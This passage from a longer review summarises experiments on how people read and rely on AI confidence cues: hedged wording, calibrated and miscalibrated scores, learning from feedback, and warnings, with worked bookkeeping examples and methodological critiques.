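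The researchers used phrases common in the output of nine models from the generation of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and early Claude. They left out plain statements such as "The answer is…" because earlier work had found that people rarely override them. People therefore seem to treat an unhedged answer, like the one Jake Moffatt got from Air Canada's chatbot, as a confident one.

In one of three experiments, each with 50 people, participants used two systems on the same 30 geography questions. One system expressed high or moderate certainty, and the other expressed moderate or low certainty. Participants relied on 95.2% of the answers given with high certainty and 9.6% of those given with low certainty. Both systems used the same phrases for moderate certainty, such as "I'm pretty sure it's…", but participants relied on these answers five percentage points less often when they came from the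 more confident system. The paper's table gives the rates as 52.4% and 57.4%, while its text gives 49% and 54%.

Participants relied more on moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure" when they came from the less confident system. This makes sense if people judge a phrase by what else the speaker might have said. "I'm pretty sure" is a step down for a system that often says "I'm certain", but it is the strongest claim the less confident system ever makes. General respect for the system can't explain the result, because participants rated the less confident system as less competent (2.45 out of 5, compared with 3.35) and fewer of them wanted to work with it again.

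The evidence for a difference this small is weaker than the reported p-value suggests. Zhou and colleagues appear to have drawn 1,000 random resamples of the data for each system and treated them as separate observations in a t-test. That makes almost any difference statistically significant, however few people took part.

Subject matter had a slightly larger effect. People relied on phrases of moderate certainty 59.8% of the time for abstract algebra and 58.5% for college mathematics, but only 49.6% for law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people think computers are good at calculation, although a language model may not be calculating anything. Participants may also have expected an algebra answer to be harder to look up.

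The remaining experiment tested conversational style. One of two otherwise identical systems began half of its replies with a friendly phrase such as "I'm happy to help!" This raised participants' ratings of its warmth by 33% and of its competence by 8%, but raised reliance by only 1.7%. According to the paper's abstract, people rely 30% more on models they find more competent. This figure compares participants who formed different impressions of the friendly system, so it does not measure the effect of the friendly phrases. Relying on the system more may also have led participants to rate it more highly.

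### Speed and assumed ability

*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) examines how people judge confidence when there are no words to interpret. It reports seven experiments with 52 to 113 people each. In most of them, participants watched a person or an artificial agent make a series of choices and rated how confident it seemed in each one, from 0 to 100, which measures inferred confidence directly.

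The first experiment used pairs of grainy images, one of which contained a faint striped pattern. Participants watched "another person" and a "robot" try to pick the image with the pattern. A computer generated the choices and response times of both from the same earlier participant's results, so neither was faster or more accurate on average.

Participants took fast choices as a sign of confidence, slightly more so for the robot than for the person. Correct choices also seemed more confident than wrong ones, especially when the pattern was easy to see. Both inferences are sensible, since people tend to answer faster and more accurately when they are sure. But participants also rated the robot as more confident overall (54.2) than the person (45.7).

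| Experiment | Task | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot with human-like behaviour | Find the pattern | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| 2. Robot with fast, regular responses | Find the pattern | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| 3. "Computer algorithm", no picture | Find the pattern | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| 4. "Computer algorithm" | Which country has more people? | 63.2 | 59.1 |

In the sixth experiment, participants saw judgements of which emotion a face showed, and overall they did not rate the algorithm and the person significantly differently in confidence. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people see a machine as more confident when they expect it to be more accurate, and tested this in the seventh experiment. Participants first watched two algorithms make 44 choices each and learned after every choice whether it was right. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. In the next stage both were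 right 65% of the time, but participants rated the one with the better record as more confident (58.9 compared with 55.1).

Belief in a system's accuracy raises inferred confidence, but perhaps not enough to explain the whole difference between machines and people. A 25-point advantage in past accuracy added 3.75 points to the confidence rating. At that rate, participants in the first experiment would have had to believe the robot was 57 percentage points more accurate than the person to produce the 8.5-point difference in confidence. Long-held beliefs about accuracy may well affect inferred confidence more than a few minutes of observation does. Still, Colombatto and Fleming think people probably also have a general tendency to see AI as confident, independently of how accurate they think it is.

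The difference between the robot and the person was largest at the start. It shrank as participants watched more choices, as one would expect if they began with a belief and revised it, but it had not disappeared by the end.

In the fifth experiment, participants made a choice, then saw the choice of a person or an algorithm and could change their own. When the adviser disagreed with them, the odds that they would switch were about four times as high if the adviser was an algorithm. Participants did not rate the adviser's confidence in this experiment, so they may have switched because they thought the algorithm was more accurate, regardless of how confident it seemed.

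How far this applies to chatbots is uncertain. A choice between two images takes a second or less, while a reasoning model may take minutes to answer, and users might interpret the wait as care instead of doubt. The researchers registered their plans for the experiments between December 2022 and September 2024, and people's ideas of what AI can do have probably changed since then.

### Words or prior beliefs

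To find out whether people infer confidence from the wording or from beliefs they already hold, an experiment has to vary one and keep the other the same.

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues, default explanations | Only the questions and answers | Source | Trust |
| Steyvers and colleagues, altered explanations | Stated certainty and length | Question and answer | Trust |
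| Kim and colleagues, hedges | Opening words | The rest of the response | Trust and reliance |
| Zhou and colleagues, two systems | The system's other phrases | The moderate phrases | Reliance |
| Colombatto and Fleming, person or machine | Label | Typical behaviour | Inferred confidence |
| Colombatto and Fleming, two algorithms | Past accuracy | Later behaviour | Inferred confidence |

The calibration gap, the best-known of these results, doesn't establish that assured wording causes overtrust. Readers of the default explanations may have overestimated the answers' accuracy because the text sounded assured, or because they already thought AI systems were usually right. Showing the same explanations under a person's name, or telling readers beforehand that about half of the answers were wrong, would have helped to distinguish these causes.

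The other experiments show that wording changes trust when the source is the same, and that the source changes inferred confidence when there are no words. Their relative importance is harder to judge, because the designs exaggerate different cues. Zhou and colleagues hid the answers, so participants had little to go on except the phrase, and moving from low to high certainty raised reliance by more than 80 points. In the medical experiment, where people could read the whole response and search the internet, first-person hedges lowered agreement by only 6 points. Colombatto and Fleming's participants saw no explanations or hedges, which left more room for their beliefs about machines to influence their judgments.

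It seems likely, then, that people judge confidence mainly by explicit hedges when an answer contains them, and rely more on their prior beliefs about the source when it doesn't. No experiment here tests this by varying both the hedging and the stated source. Such an experiment would show people the same answer, with or without hedges, attributed to either a person or an AI system, and ask how confident the source seemed and how likely the answer was to be right. If the stated source made a large difference only for answers without hedges, clearer hedging could correct much of people's overestimation of AI. If it made the same difference for both, developers would also have to change what people believe about the system before they read its answers.

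## How people use a stated confidence score

A percentage is less ambiguous than a hedge such as "I'm pretty sure". If it is well calibrated, the user also knows how likely the answer is to be right. People respond to such scores, but they don't always make better decisions with them.

### Better-placed trust, same accuracy

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran an early test with 72 online workers. Each worker predicted whether each of 40 people in a 1994 US census file earned more than $50,000, based on eight facts about the person, such as age, occupation and marital status. The worker then chose to submit either that prediction or a machine-learning model's. Half of the workers chose without seeing the model's prediction. A right answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2 cents. Half of the workers saw the model's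 confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

Workers who saw no scores used the model's prediction about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who saw scores used it more when the model's confidence was above 80%, and seemed to use it slightly less when confidence was below 60%. Designers would want this pattern, but the workers' final predictions were no more accurate with scores than without. The workers had room to improve, since they were right 65% of the time alone and the model was right 75% of the time.

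The score gives the chance that the model is right, but workers also need to know whether the model is more likely to be right than they are. In this experiment, the model was more likely to be right at every level of confidence. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so workers had no better answers when its confidence was low. When its confidence was high, they mostly agreed with it already.

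A simple calculation shows how reliance can change a lot while accuracy barely moves. If someone follows the model in a random share of disagreements, their accuracy rises by

share followed × (model's accuracy − own accuracy)

Suppose half of the cases are high-confidence and half are low-confidence, with these invented figures:

| Model's confidence | Model right | Person right alone | Disagreements followed, without and with scores | Gain in points, without and with scores |
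|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 80% | 50%, 70% | 5.0, 7.0 |
| Low | 60% | 55% | 50%, 30% | 2.5, 1.5 |
| Average | 75% | 67.5% | | 3.75, 4.25 |

The scores shift reliance by 20 points in each group but raise accuracy by only half a point, whereas following the model every time would raise it by 7.5 points. Even a score as low as 60% is not a reason for a person to use their own judgement if they would be right only 55% of the time.

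Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence scores may help more when people know things the model doesn't. They tried to create this situation by withholding marital status from the model for half of the workers, but this made no significant difference to how much those workers relied on the model. The model was nearly as accurate without that fact (83%, compared with 84%), so the workers' extra knowledge probably helped them little. The experiment was also small, with nine workers in each of its eight versions, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

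### Scores that are too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, examined what happens when the scores are wrong. Participants had to identify whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence percentage, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third. After ten practice tasks, participants judged whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, then did 30 more tasks.

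In the first experiment, 126 people received no feedback on whether any answer was right. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident. Guessing among the three options would have given 33%. Most thought the scores were appropriate.

Li and colleagues call this overtrust in the scores. Participants with the overconfident AI followed more wrong answers than those with the calibrated AI, and participants with the underconfident AI followed fewer right ones. This doesn't show that they reasoned badly, because they could check the AI's answers only against their own guesses. Even full feedback on ten tasks would have been weak evidence of miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated system with 80% confidence in each answer gets seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time.

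In the second experiment, the researchers told 126 new participants before the practice tasks whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback on each practice answer and on overall accuracy. This time 74% recognised the overconfident AI and 76% the underconfident one.

| Experiment | AI's average confidence | Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Gain in accuracy (points) |
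|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 60% | 29.6% | 16.7% | 6.5 |
| No support | 70% (calibrated) | 28.2% | 27.0% | 11.9 |
| No support | 80% | 41.3% | 26.8% | 7.2 |
| Told and given feedback | 60% | 32.1% | 19.7% | 7.0 |
| Told and given feedback | 70% (calibrated) | 29.1% | 27.3% | 12.5 |
| Told and given feedback | 80% | 31.6% | 19.6% | 8.0 |

Li and colleagues define misuse as switching to a wrong AI answer. Without support, misuse was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the calibrated one. The shares in the column for right answers look low because they include tasks that participants had already got right alone. The AI was right on 21 of the 30 tasks. Someone who is right 65% of the time alone, the average for these photographs, needs its help on only about seven of those 21. With calibrated scores, participants switched to the right answer on nearly six.

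If the calibrated groups also started at about 65%, they finished at around 77%, above the AI's 70%. People and the AI must therefore have made different mistakes, unlike in the income experiment.

Telling participants that the AI was overconfident reduced misuse to 32%, close to the level with calibrated scores. But they also switched to fewer right answers, and their gain of 8.0 points was not significantly different from the 7.2 points without this information. Telling participants that the AI was underconfident did not significantly change switching or accuracy.

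One possible reason is that the warning exaggerated the AI's overconfidence. Its example was an AI that states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. A participant who subtracted 20 points from an 80% score would arrive at 60%, which is lower than the average person's accuracy without the AI. However, the underconfident group saw an equally exaggerated example in the other direction. That should have made them rely on the AI much more, but it didn't.

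Li and colleagues suggest that distrust of the scores spread to the answers. On a seven-point scale, trust in the AI's predictions was 4.4 among people told that the AI was overconfident, compared with 5.2 among those who weren't told. For the underconfident AI, the figures were 4.4 and 5.0. The AI was equally accurate in every group, so the lower trust was unwarranted. Because participants received the warning and the feedback together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Ten tasks may also be too few to learn how to correct a skewed score. *Learning to Trust* (2026) examines this kind of learning with repeated practice.

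### High scores on the wrong answers

Li and colleagues set the confidence scores too high or too low on average. Giving high scores to wrong answers and low scores to right ones is more damaging. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested this with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, saw advice the researchers had scripted, and answered again. The advice was right on half of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working without advice got about 26% of the puzzles right.

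The advice came with a label of high, medium or low confidence instead of a percentage. Fregosi and colleagues counted a label as calibrated if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, and as miscalibrated if it was the reverse. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, seven had miscalibrated labels and five had medium labels. Accuracy rose by 20 points on the puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated labels.

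People tended to give up right answers when wrong advice had high confidence, and to keep wrong answers when correct advice had low confidence. An index of how strongly people resist correct advice was 6.29 for puzzles with miscalibrated labels and 0.54 for those with calibrated labels.

"Calibrated" has a stricter meaning here than usual. A well-calibrated system is sometimes wrong at high confidence, but these calibrated labels were always high for correct advice and low for incorrect advice. The labels they were compared with were exactly reversed, so the 18-point difference is probably larger than ordinary calibration could achieve. Some of the difference may also come from the puzzles themselves, because each puzzle had the same advice and label for everyone.

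Every participant saw both kinds of label from what appeared to be one AI. Only eight of the 15 high or low labels correctly indicated whether the answer was right, which is barely better than chance. Participants would have done best to ignore the labels and follow every answer, which would have solved half of the puzzles, but nobody had given them the information to work that out.

### How a calibrated score can still mislead

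Even a perfectly calibrated score can lead a sensible person to the wrong decision. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove this for yes-or-no questions where the AI gives a probability of "yes" and the user has their own view.

A modest assumption about rational users is that if they would answer "yes" at a given level of the AI's confidence and their own, they would still answer "yes" if either rose and nothing else changed. But a confidence score can be right on average over all users' views and still be wrong for users with a particular view.

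Suppose the bookkeeper has 200 expenses to classify as deductible or not. The AI gives each a probability of being deductible, and she has her own hunch about each one.

| AI's probability | Her hunch | Expenses | Deductible | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | No | 50 | 5 (10%) | No |
| 40% | Yes | 50 | 35 (70%) | Yes |
| 60% | No | 50 | 40 (80%) | Yes |
| 60% | Yes | 50 | 20 (40%) | No |

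The AI is perfectly calibrated, because 40 of the 100 expenses it scores at 40% are deductible, as are 60 of the 100 it scores at 60%. Her hunches are also informative, since 55% of the expenses she thinks are deductible are, compared with 45% of the others. Yet when she thinks an expense is deductible and the AI scores it at 60%, the best answer is that it isn't deductible. This could happen if receipts that mention a conference make both her "yes" and a 60% score more likely, although most of those trips were holidays.

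Choosing the best answer in each row gives 150 right answers out of 200. But to do that, she would have to answer "yes" when her hunch is "yes" and the AI says 40%, then switch to "no" when the AI's figure rises to 60%. If she never reverses herself this way, she can get at most 140 right, by answering "yes" whenever her hunch or the AI's figure favors "yes".

The score avoids this problem if it is aligned with her confidence, meaning the true chance of "yes" never falls when the AI's score or her own confidence rises. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that when the score is perfectly aligned, at least one of the best possible rules has no such reversals. A slight misalignment causes a correspondingly small loss.

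One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the user's confidence. The system would first ask the bookkeeper for her hunch, then show 10%, 70%, 80% or 40%, depending on the row. She would get all 150 right by answering "yes" whenever the figure was above 50%. A more accurate AI wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because even a score that makes perfect use of the information available to the AI leaves out what only she can see.

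The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. A bookkeeper who kept careful records could also find the exception in the last row of the table, though few people would look for it.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, then tested the idea with a card game. Of the 703 people they recruited, 302 supplied data for adjusting the scores and about 100 played in each of four groups. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. The player then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change the guess. Each point won added £0.12 to the player's pay.

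The AI's probabilities were calibrated by design. To vary alignment, the researchers biased which cards players saw. In the least aligned group, the visible cards made the pile look more like the AI's figure than it really was. For example, if the AI's figure was 54% red and the pile was really 46% red, the player tended to see too many red cards and then made the same mistake as the AI. Of the two better-aligned groups, one saw cards biased away from the AI's figure, and the other saw cards with no bias.

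When a player's first guess was not the best one for the pile, players in the two better-aligned groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. Calibration can't explain the difference, because the measured calibration error in the rounds played was lowest in the least aligned of these three groups (0.036, compared with 0.055 and 0.090).

The groups differed in the cards they saw as well as in alignment, so this support may be weaker than it seems. Players in the least aligned group were often wrong in the same direction as the AI, so they couldn't tell from its score that they were wrong. Players whose cards were biased away from the AI's figure were more often wrong when the AI disagreed with them. If all players had made the best use of the two confidence levels without reversals, the groups would have differed very little in accuracy,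 so the reversals in the proof can't account for most of the difference.

The fourth group is a better test, because its players saw cards with the same bias as the least aligned group's, but with scores that the researchers had realigned. The improvement was about 2 percentage points for both good and bad first guesses, though the evidence for it was weak when the first guess was bad. The adjustment removed less than half of the maximum misalignment, so a more thorough one might help more.

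### Knowing one's own ability

A person choosing between their own answer and an AI's needs to know how good their own answer is. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters. They asked 732 participants to judge from photographs the probability that each of 160 people was over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 participants also saw an AI's probability, while the other 239 never did. The researchers told the 493 that the AI's probabilities were calibrated, and that it was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. A payment rule rewarded participants for reporting honest probabilities.

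Seeing the AI's advice as a probability raised participants' accuracy by about 6.9 percentage points compared with those who had no AI help, who were right 65.5% of the time. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answers without scores, so it can't show what the scores themselves added.

The researchers used the photographs without AI to measure each person's ability (the share they got right) and self-calibration (how closely their average confidence matched that share). Their regression implies roughly these gains for people one standard deviation above or below the average on each measure:

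| | Good self-calibration | Poor self-calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 9.7 points | 7.0 points |
| High ability | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

People with low ability have more to gain from a good adviser, and those who know their ability is low are more willing to accept its advice. But 79.5% of participants were overconfident when working alone, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points. More confident people did relatively badly on photographs where the AI was right, presumably because they overruled it, while less confident people did relatively badly where it was wrong.

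Caplin and colleagues also estimated what would happen if everyone were perfectly calibrated about themselves. AI help narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker performers by 61% in this simulation, compared with 34% in reality. But the study didn't assign people's level of self-calibration, so a related trait, such as attentiveness, could explain some of its apparent benefit. The result did hold after the researchers controlled for scores on a short intelligence test. Training people to be better calibrated may also achieve less than in the simulation, since better self-calibration didn't stop Ma and colleagues' participants from accepting wrong advice.

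In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 68% of participants did worse than if they had copied the AI's answers, even with calibrated scores and an honest description of the AI's ability. People with AI help were right 49.8% of the time, although the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Self-confidence seems to be one reason. Each extra point on the scale of initial confidence was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting an AI answer that conflicted with the person's own.

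### When the AI's confidence rubs off

Seeing an AI's confidence scores can also change people's confidence in themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to make 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI that stated its confidence, then 40 more alone. The AI acted as an adviser, an equal partner or a decision-maker under human supervision. Participants' confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's confidence while they worked with it, and stayed closer to it when they worked alone again. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were right weakened the effect.

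While an AI is helping, some increase in people's confidence is reasonable, because a decision supported by reliable advice is more likely to be right. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their decisions was 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low.

The change in confidence is harder to justify once the person stops using the AI, because feeling more confident after an hour with a confident system doesn't make them more accurate. Suppose someone who is right 60% of the time starts out 60% confident in their answers, but their confidence rises to 75%. They would now prefer their own answers to those of a system they know is right 70% of the time, making them 10 percentage points less accurate than if they used the system's answers.

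Drift can also make people look better calibrated than they are. In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) found that 90.6% of 128 people were overconfident about their income predictions without AI. In a further study of 159 people, those who answered first and then saw a calibrated AI's answer became more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did for people without AI. But Cau and Spano attribute these gains to people agreeing too much with the AI's answers and scores, rather than critically assessing its advice. An overconfident system would presumably have made the same people worse calibrated.

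A system that adjusts its scores to the user's own confidence would need to record that confidence before showing a score. Even then, scores from earlier questions might influence the user's initial confidence.

### What a calibrated score can do

A calibrated score is most useful when the alternative to accepting an answer is something other than the user's own judgement. Suppose each check costs the bookkeeper $15 and each wrong answer costs her $100 in penalties. Her AI is right 80% of the time overall, with a calibrated score of 90% on half of its answers and 70% on the other half. Without scores, she should check every answer, at $15 each. With scores, she can skip the checks at 90%, where the expected penalty is $10, and keep them at 70%. Her average cost falls to $12.50 per answer, and she doesn't need to know tax law or how good her own judgement is.

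The saving depends on the scores separating safer answers from riskier ones. A calibrated 80% on every answer would save her nothing.

A confidence score can't settle a disagreement between a user and an AI, because it doesn't measure how likely the user's own answer is to be right. Even a well-calibrated score only gives the average accuracy of answers with that score. If the user has a receipt that the AI hasn't seen, and it contradicts an answer given with 90% confidence, the chance that the answer is right may be far below 90%.

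## How feedback, experience and warnings change trust

People could correct for an AI system's overconfidence if they knew about it. They might learn from experience, by comparing the system's confidence with the right answers, or from a warning. Experience can teach them within minutes, but only if someone keeps telling them the right answers. Warnings are easier to supply, but they can make people reject good answers as well as bad ones.

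### Learning what a score means

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers gave 200 people a task with 50 rounds. In each round, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that claim. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could beat chance only by working out what the confidence scores meant. Each correct judgement earned one cent.

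The AI was right half the time for everyone, but the researchers varied how its confidence related to its accuracy.

| AI's confidence | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
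| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

In the first ten rounds, participants accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers. In the last ten, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. So they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of the AI.

Reversed scores were much harder to learn. In the group that saw them, 44% of participants judged 60% or fewer of the last 20 answers correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. These participants had mostly stopped responding to the scores, but they hadn't learned to treat a high score as a sign that the answer was likely wrong.

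Li and Steyvers model the learning with two quantities that change from round to round. If the AI states confidence c, the participant gives the answer a chance v of being right, where

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The number b is baseline trust, and w is how strongly the participant responds to the score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. At the start, the average estimates were 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w. A person with those values reads a score of 90% as 89% but 50% as 65%, so people began by taking high scores almost literally and trusting middling ones too much.

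After each round, the participant compares v with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both quantities:

new b = b + α_b × (g − v)

new w = w + α_w × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α_b and α_w set the size of the adjustment and can differ after right and wrong answers. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first used to describe conditioning. With the overconfident AI, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9. At that level, a score of 50% suggests only a 13% chance that the answer is right. The model's predictions matched 75% of participants' judgements.

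The scores in this experiment were far more informative than real ones, with an AUROC above 0.99, compared with about 0.75 for the token probabilities of the chatbots that Steyvers and colleagues tested. Given how the researchers generated the scores, the overconfident AI was right about 95% of the time when it displayed 80% confidence, but only about 1% of the time when it displayed 60%. Participants only had to find a cut-off between the two. People would probably need many more rounds to learn that a system is right 65% of the time when it displays 80% confidence, because each outcome would be much less informative.

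### When nobody supplies the right answer

Everyone in that experiment received feedback, so it can't show how much people would learn without it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied the feedback. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered those again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for whichever answer they assigned it.

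In the first four conversations, a "helpful" model always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one for the wrong answer. The fifth conversation tested what participants had learned. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth conversation was about the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants saw only a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The table shows the share who switched to the wrong answer.

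| Form of advice | Feedback after each question | Model previously helpful | Model previously unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Hint | No | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people learned to trust the helpful model and doubt the unhelpful one. Without feedback, a perfect record and four straight errors had a similar effect, since the difference between 38% and 48% was not significant.

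The 67% who gave up a right answer to follow the model did not necessarily trust it too much. Feedback had just shown them that it got four out of four questions right, which was a good reason to rely on it. Their own confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Across the experiments, about 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

The students were easier to persuade when they were unsure. In the first two experiments, the final question was one they had answered with little confidence. With feedback, the helpful model persuaded 95% of them and the unhelpful one 61%, even though participants rated the unhelpful model's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89% respectively.

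People noticed something wrong even without feedback. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the model disagreed with participants, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% of the time if it wasn't. But resisting some false arguments didn't make them more wary of the model later. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

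The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The participants were American adults recruited online, and all of them received feedback. Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser supported the participant's original answer, participants ended up with the answer their adviser argued for 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% of the time with a human. In first conversations where the adviser and participant disagreed, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of participants and the human advisers persuaded 50%.

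A good record also helped GPT-5 more than it helped human advisers. On the final question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants if it had been right every time and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that was not significant.

But the human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, and in 48% of conversations they had to argue against the answer they had chosen. Their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for GPT-5. The study therefore compared a fluent, well-informed persuader with an unprepared one, and it doesn't suggest that people would trust a chatbot over an expert such as an accountant.

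The evidence on missing feedback comes only from psychology students at one American university, who earned nothing for right answers. The questions were chosen to be hard, and in the first two experiments students working alone got 49% right, no better than guessing, so they knew too little to test the model's arguments well. An adviser designed to be always wrong also differs from a commercial chatbot, which makes fewer mistakes, and makes them by accident. Fewer mistakes would give users less evidence to learn from, though accidental errors might come with less persuasive arguments.

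### Why ordinary use teaches so little

The two studies are consistent. Participants who learned the right answer within seconds could correct for a badly skewed score. Those who never learned it gained little from repeated use alone and couldn't even tell a perfect adviser from a very inaccurate one.

Such feedback is uncommon outside the laboratory. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually consult chatbots about things they don't know, which makes errors hard to spot. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, and a failed job application could have many causes besides the chatbot's advice. Some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer.

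Feedback can also be one-sided. Suppose the bookkeeper's AI system gets 20 of 100 tax questions wrong, and each error costs her $100. Five errors lead her to claim too much, and the tax office sends her a penalty notice for each. The other 15 lead her to miss deductions, which nobody tells her about. If she counts every answer without a notice as right, the system seems 95% accurate. Its errors seem to cost her $5 per answer on average, when they cost $20, so she keeps skipping the accountant's $15 check. More experience of this kind would make her more certain of the wrong figure. She could avoid this by having the accountant check a random sample of all the answers.

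### Failures and successes

Failures often change trust more than successes do. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the helpful model's success rate in changing people's minds rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth. The rate for a model that was right half the time fell from 77% to 54%. The researchers conclude that trust in language models starts high and that people mostly lose it rather than gain it.

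This may partly be because trust that starts high has little room to rise. In the fourth experiment, a perfect record raised GPT-5's success only from 83% to 90%, which was not statistically significant. But the last conversation was harder to win, because only half of its claims were true, compared with most of those in the first conversations. Among conversations with an equal mix of true and false claims, success rose from 74% to 90%. The researchers had not originally planned that comparison, and a version with more data gave weaker support, but it suggests that successes can build trust too.

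In the learning model, the imbalance arises because people adjust more when an outcome surprises them. If someone gives an answer a 90% chance of being right, a success differs from their expectation by 0.1 and a failure by 0.9. Even with equal learning rates, the failure lowers baseline trust nine times as much as the success raises it. Li and Steyvers estimated rates of 0.46 after failures and 0.29 after successes for the overconfident AI, so the failure in this example would change trust about 14 times as much as the success.

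The pattern reversed for the underconfident AI, with rates of 0.14 after failures and 0.51 after successes. So failures don't always count for more, but they do when people expect the system to be right, as they usually seem to with chatbots. Surprise may not fully explain this. Right answers should be surprising once trust has fallen, and so restore it quickly, but stakes recovered only slowly in the betting game of Dhuliawala and colleagues.

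### Warnings on the answer

Where feedback is missing, designers can change what appears alongside the answer. A useful change doesn't just lower trust, but widens the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Telling participants that an AI was overconfident made them follow both less often, while first-person hedges raised accuracy in a test where half of the answers were wrong.

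Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three interventions in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two law school admission questions alone, saw advice written by GPT-4o, and answered again. Half of the advice was wrong. One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw it with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, according to their token probabilities. The fourth saw an argument that supported one answer without stating which.

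The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Intervention | Right advice refused | Wrong advice followed | Gap between right and wrong advice followed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 56% | 10 |
| Reminder to verify | 29% | 44% | 27 |
| Highlighting | 48% | 38% | 14 |
| Unstated answer | 42% | 37% | 21 |

Highlighting and the unstated answer significantly reduced the share of wrong advice people followed. Both also seemed to make people reject more correct advice, although those increases were not significant.

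The extra refusals matter because each one loses a right answer, whereas following wrong advice loses nothing if the person was already wrong. Participants working alone were right 36% of the time. If they were as likely to follow wrong advice whether or not their first answer was right, highlighting would save about 3 right answers per 100 questions and lose about 4. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people reacted the same way, highlighting would save fewer than 1 and lose about 8. A more accurate model would presumably trigger fewer highlights, so the loss might be smaller in practice.

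The reminder was the only intervention that significantly improved the researchers' overall measure of appropriate reliance, the ratio of right to wrong advice followed. This is hard to explain, because the same sentence appeared under every answer and so gave no clue about which ones were wrong. People who saw the reminder spent about as long on the advice as people who didn't, which suggests that it didn't make them read more carefully. The result was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so it may be due to chance. None of the interventions significantly changed final accuracy. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day.

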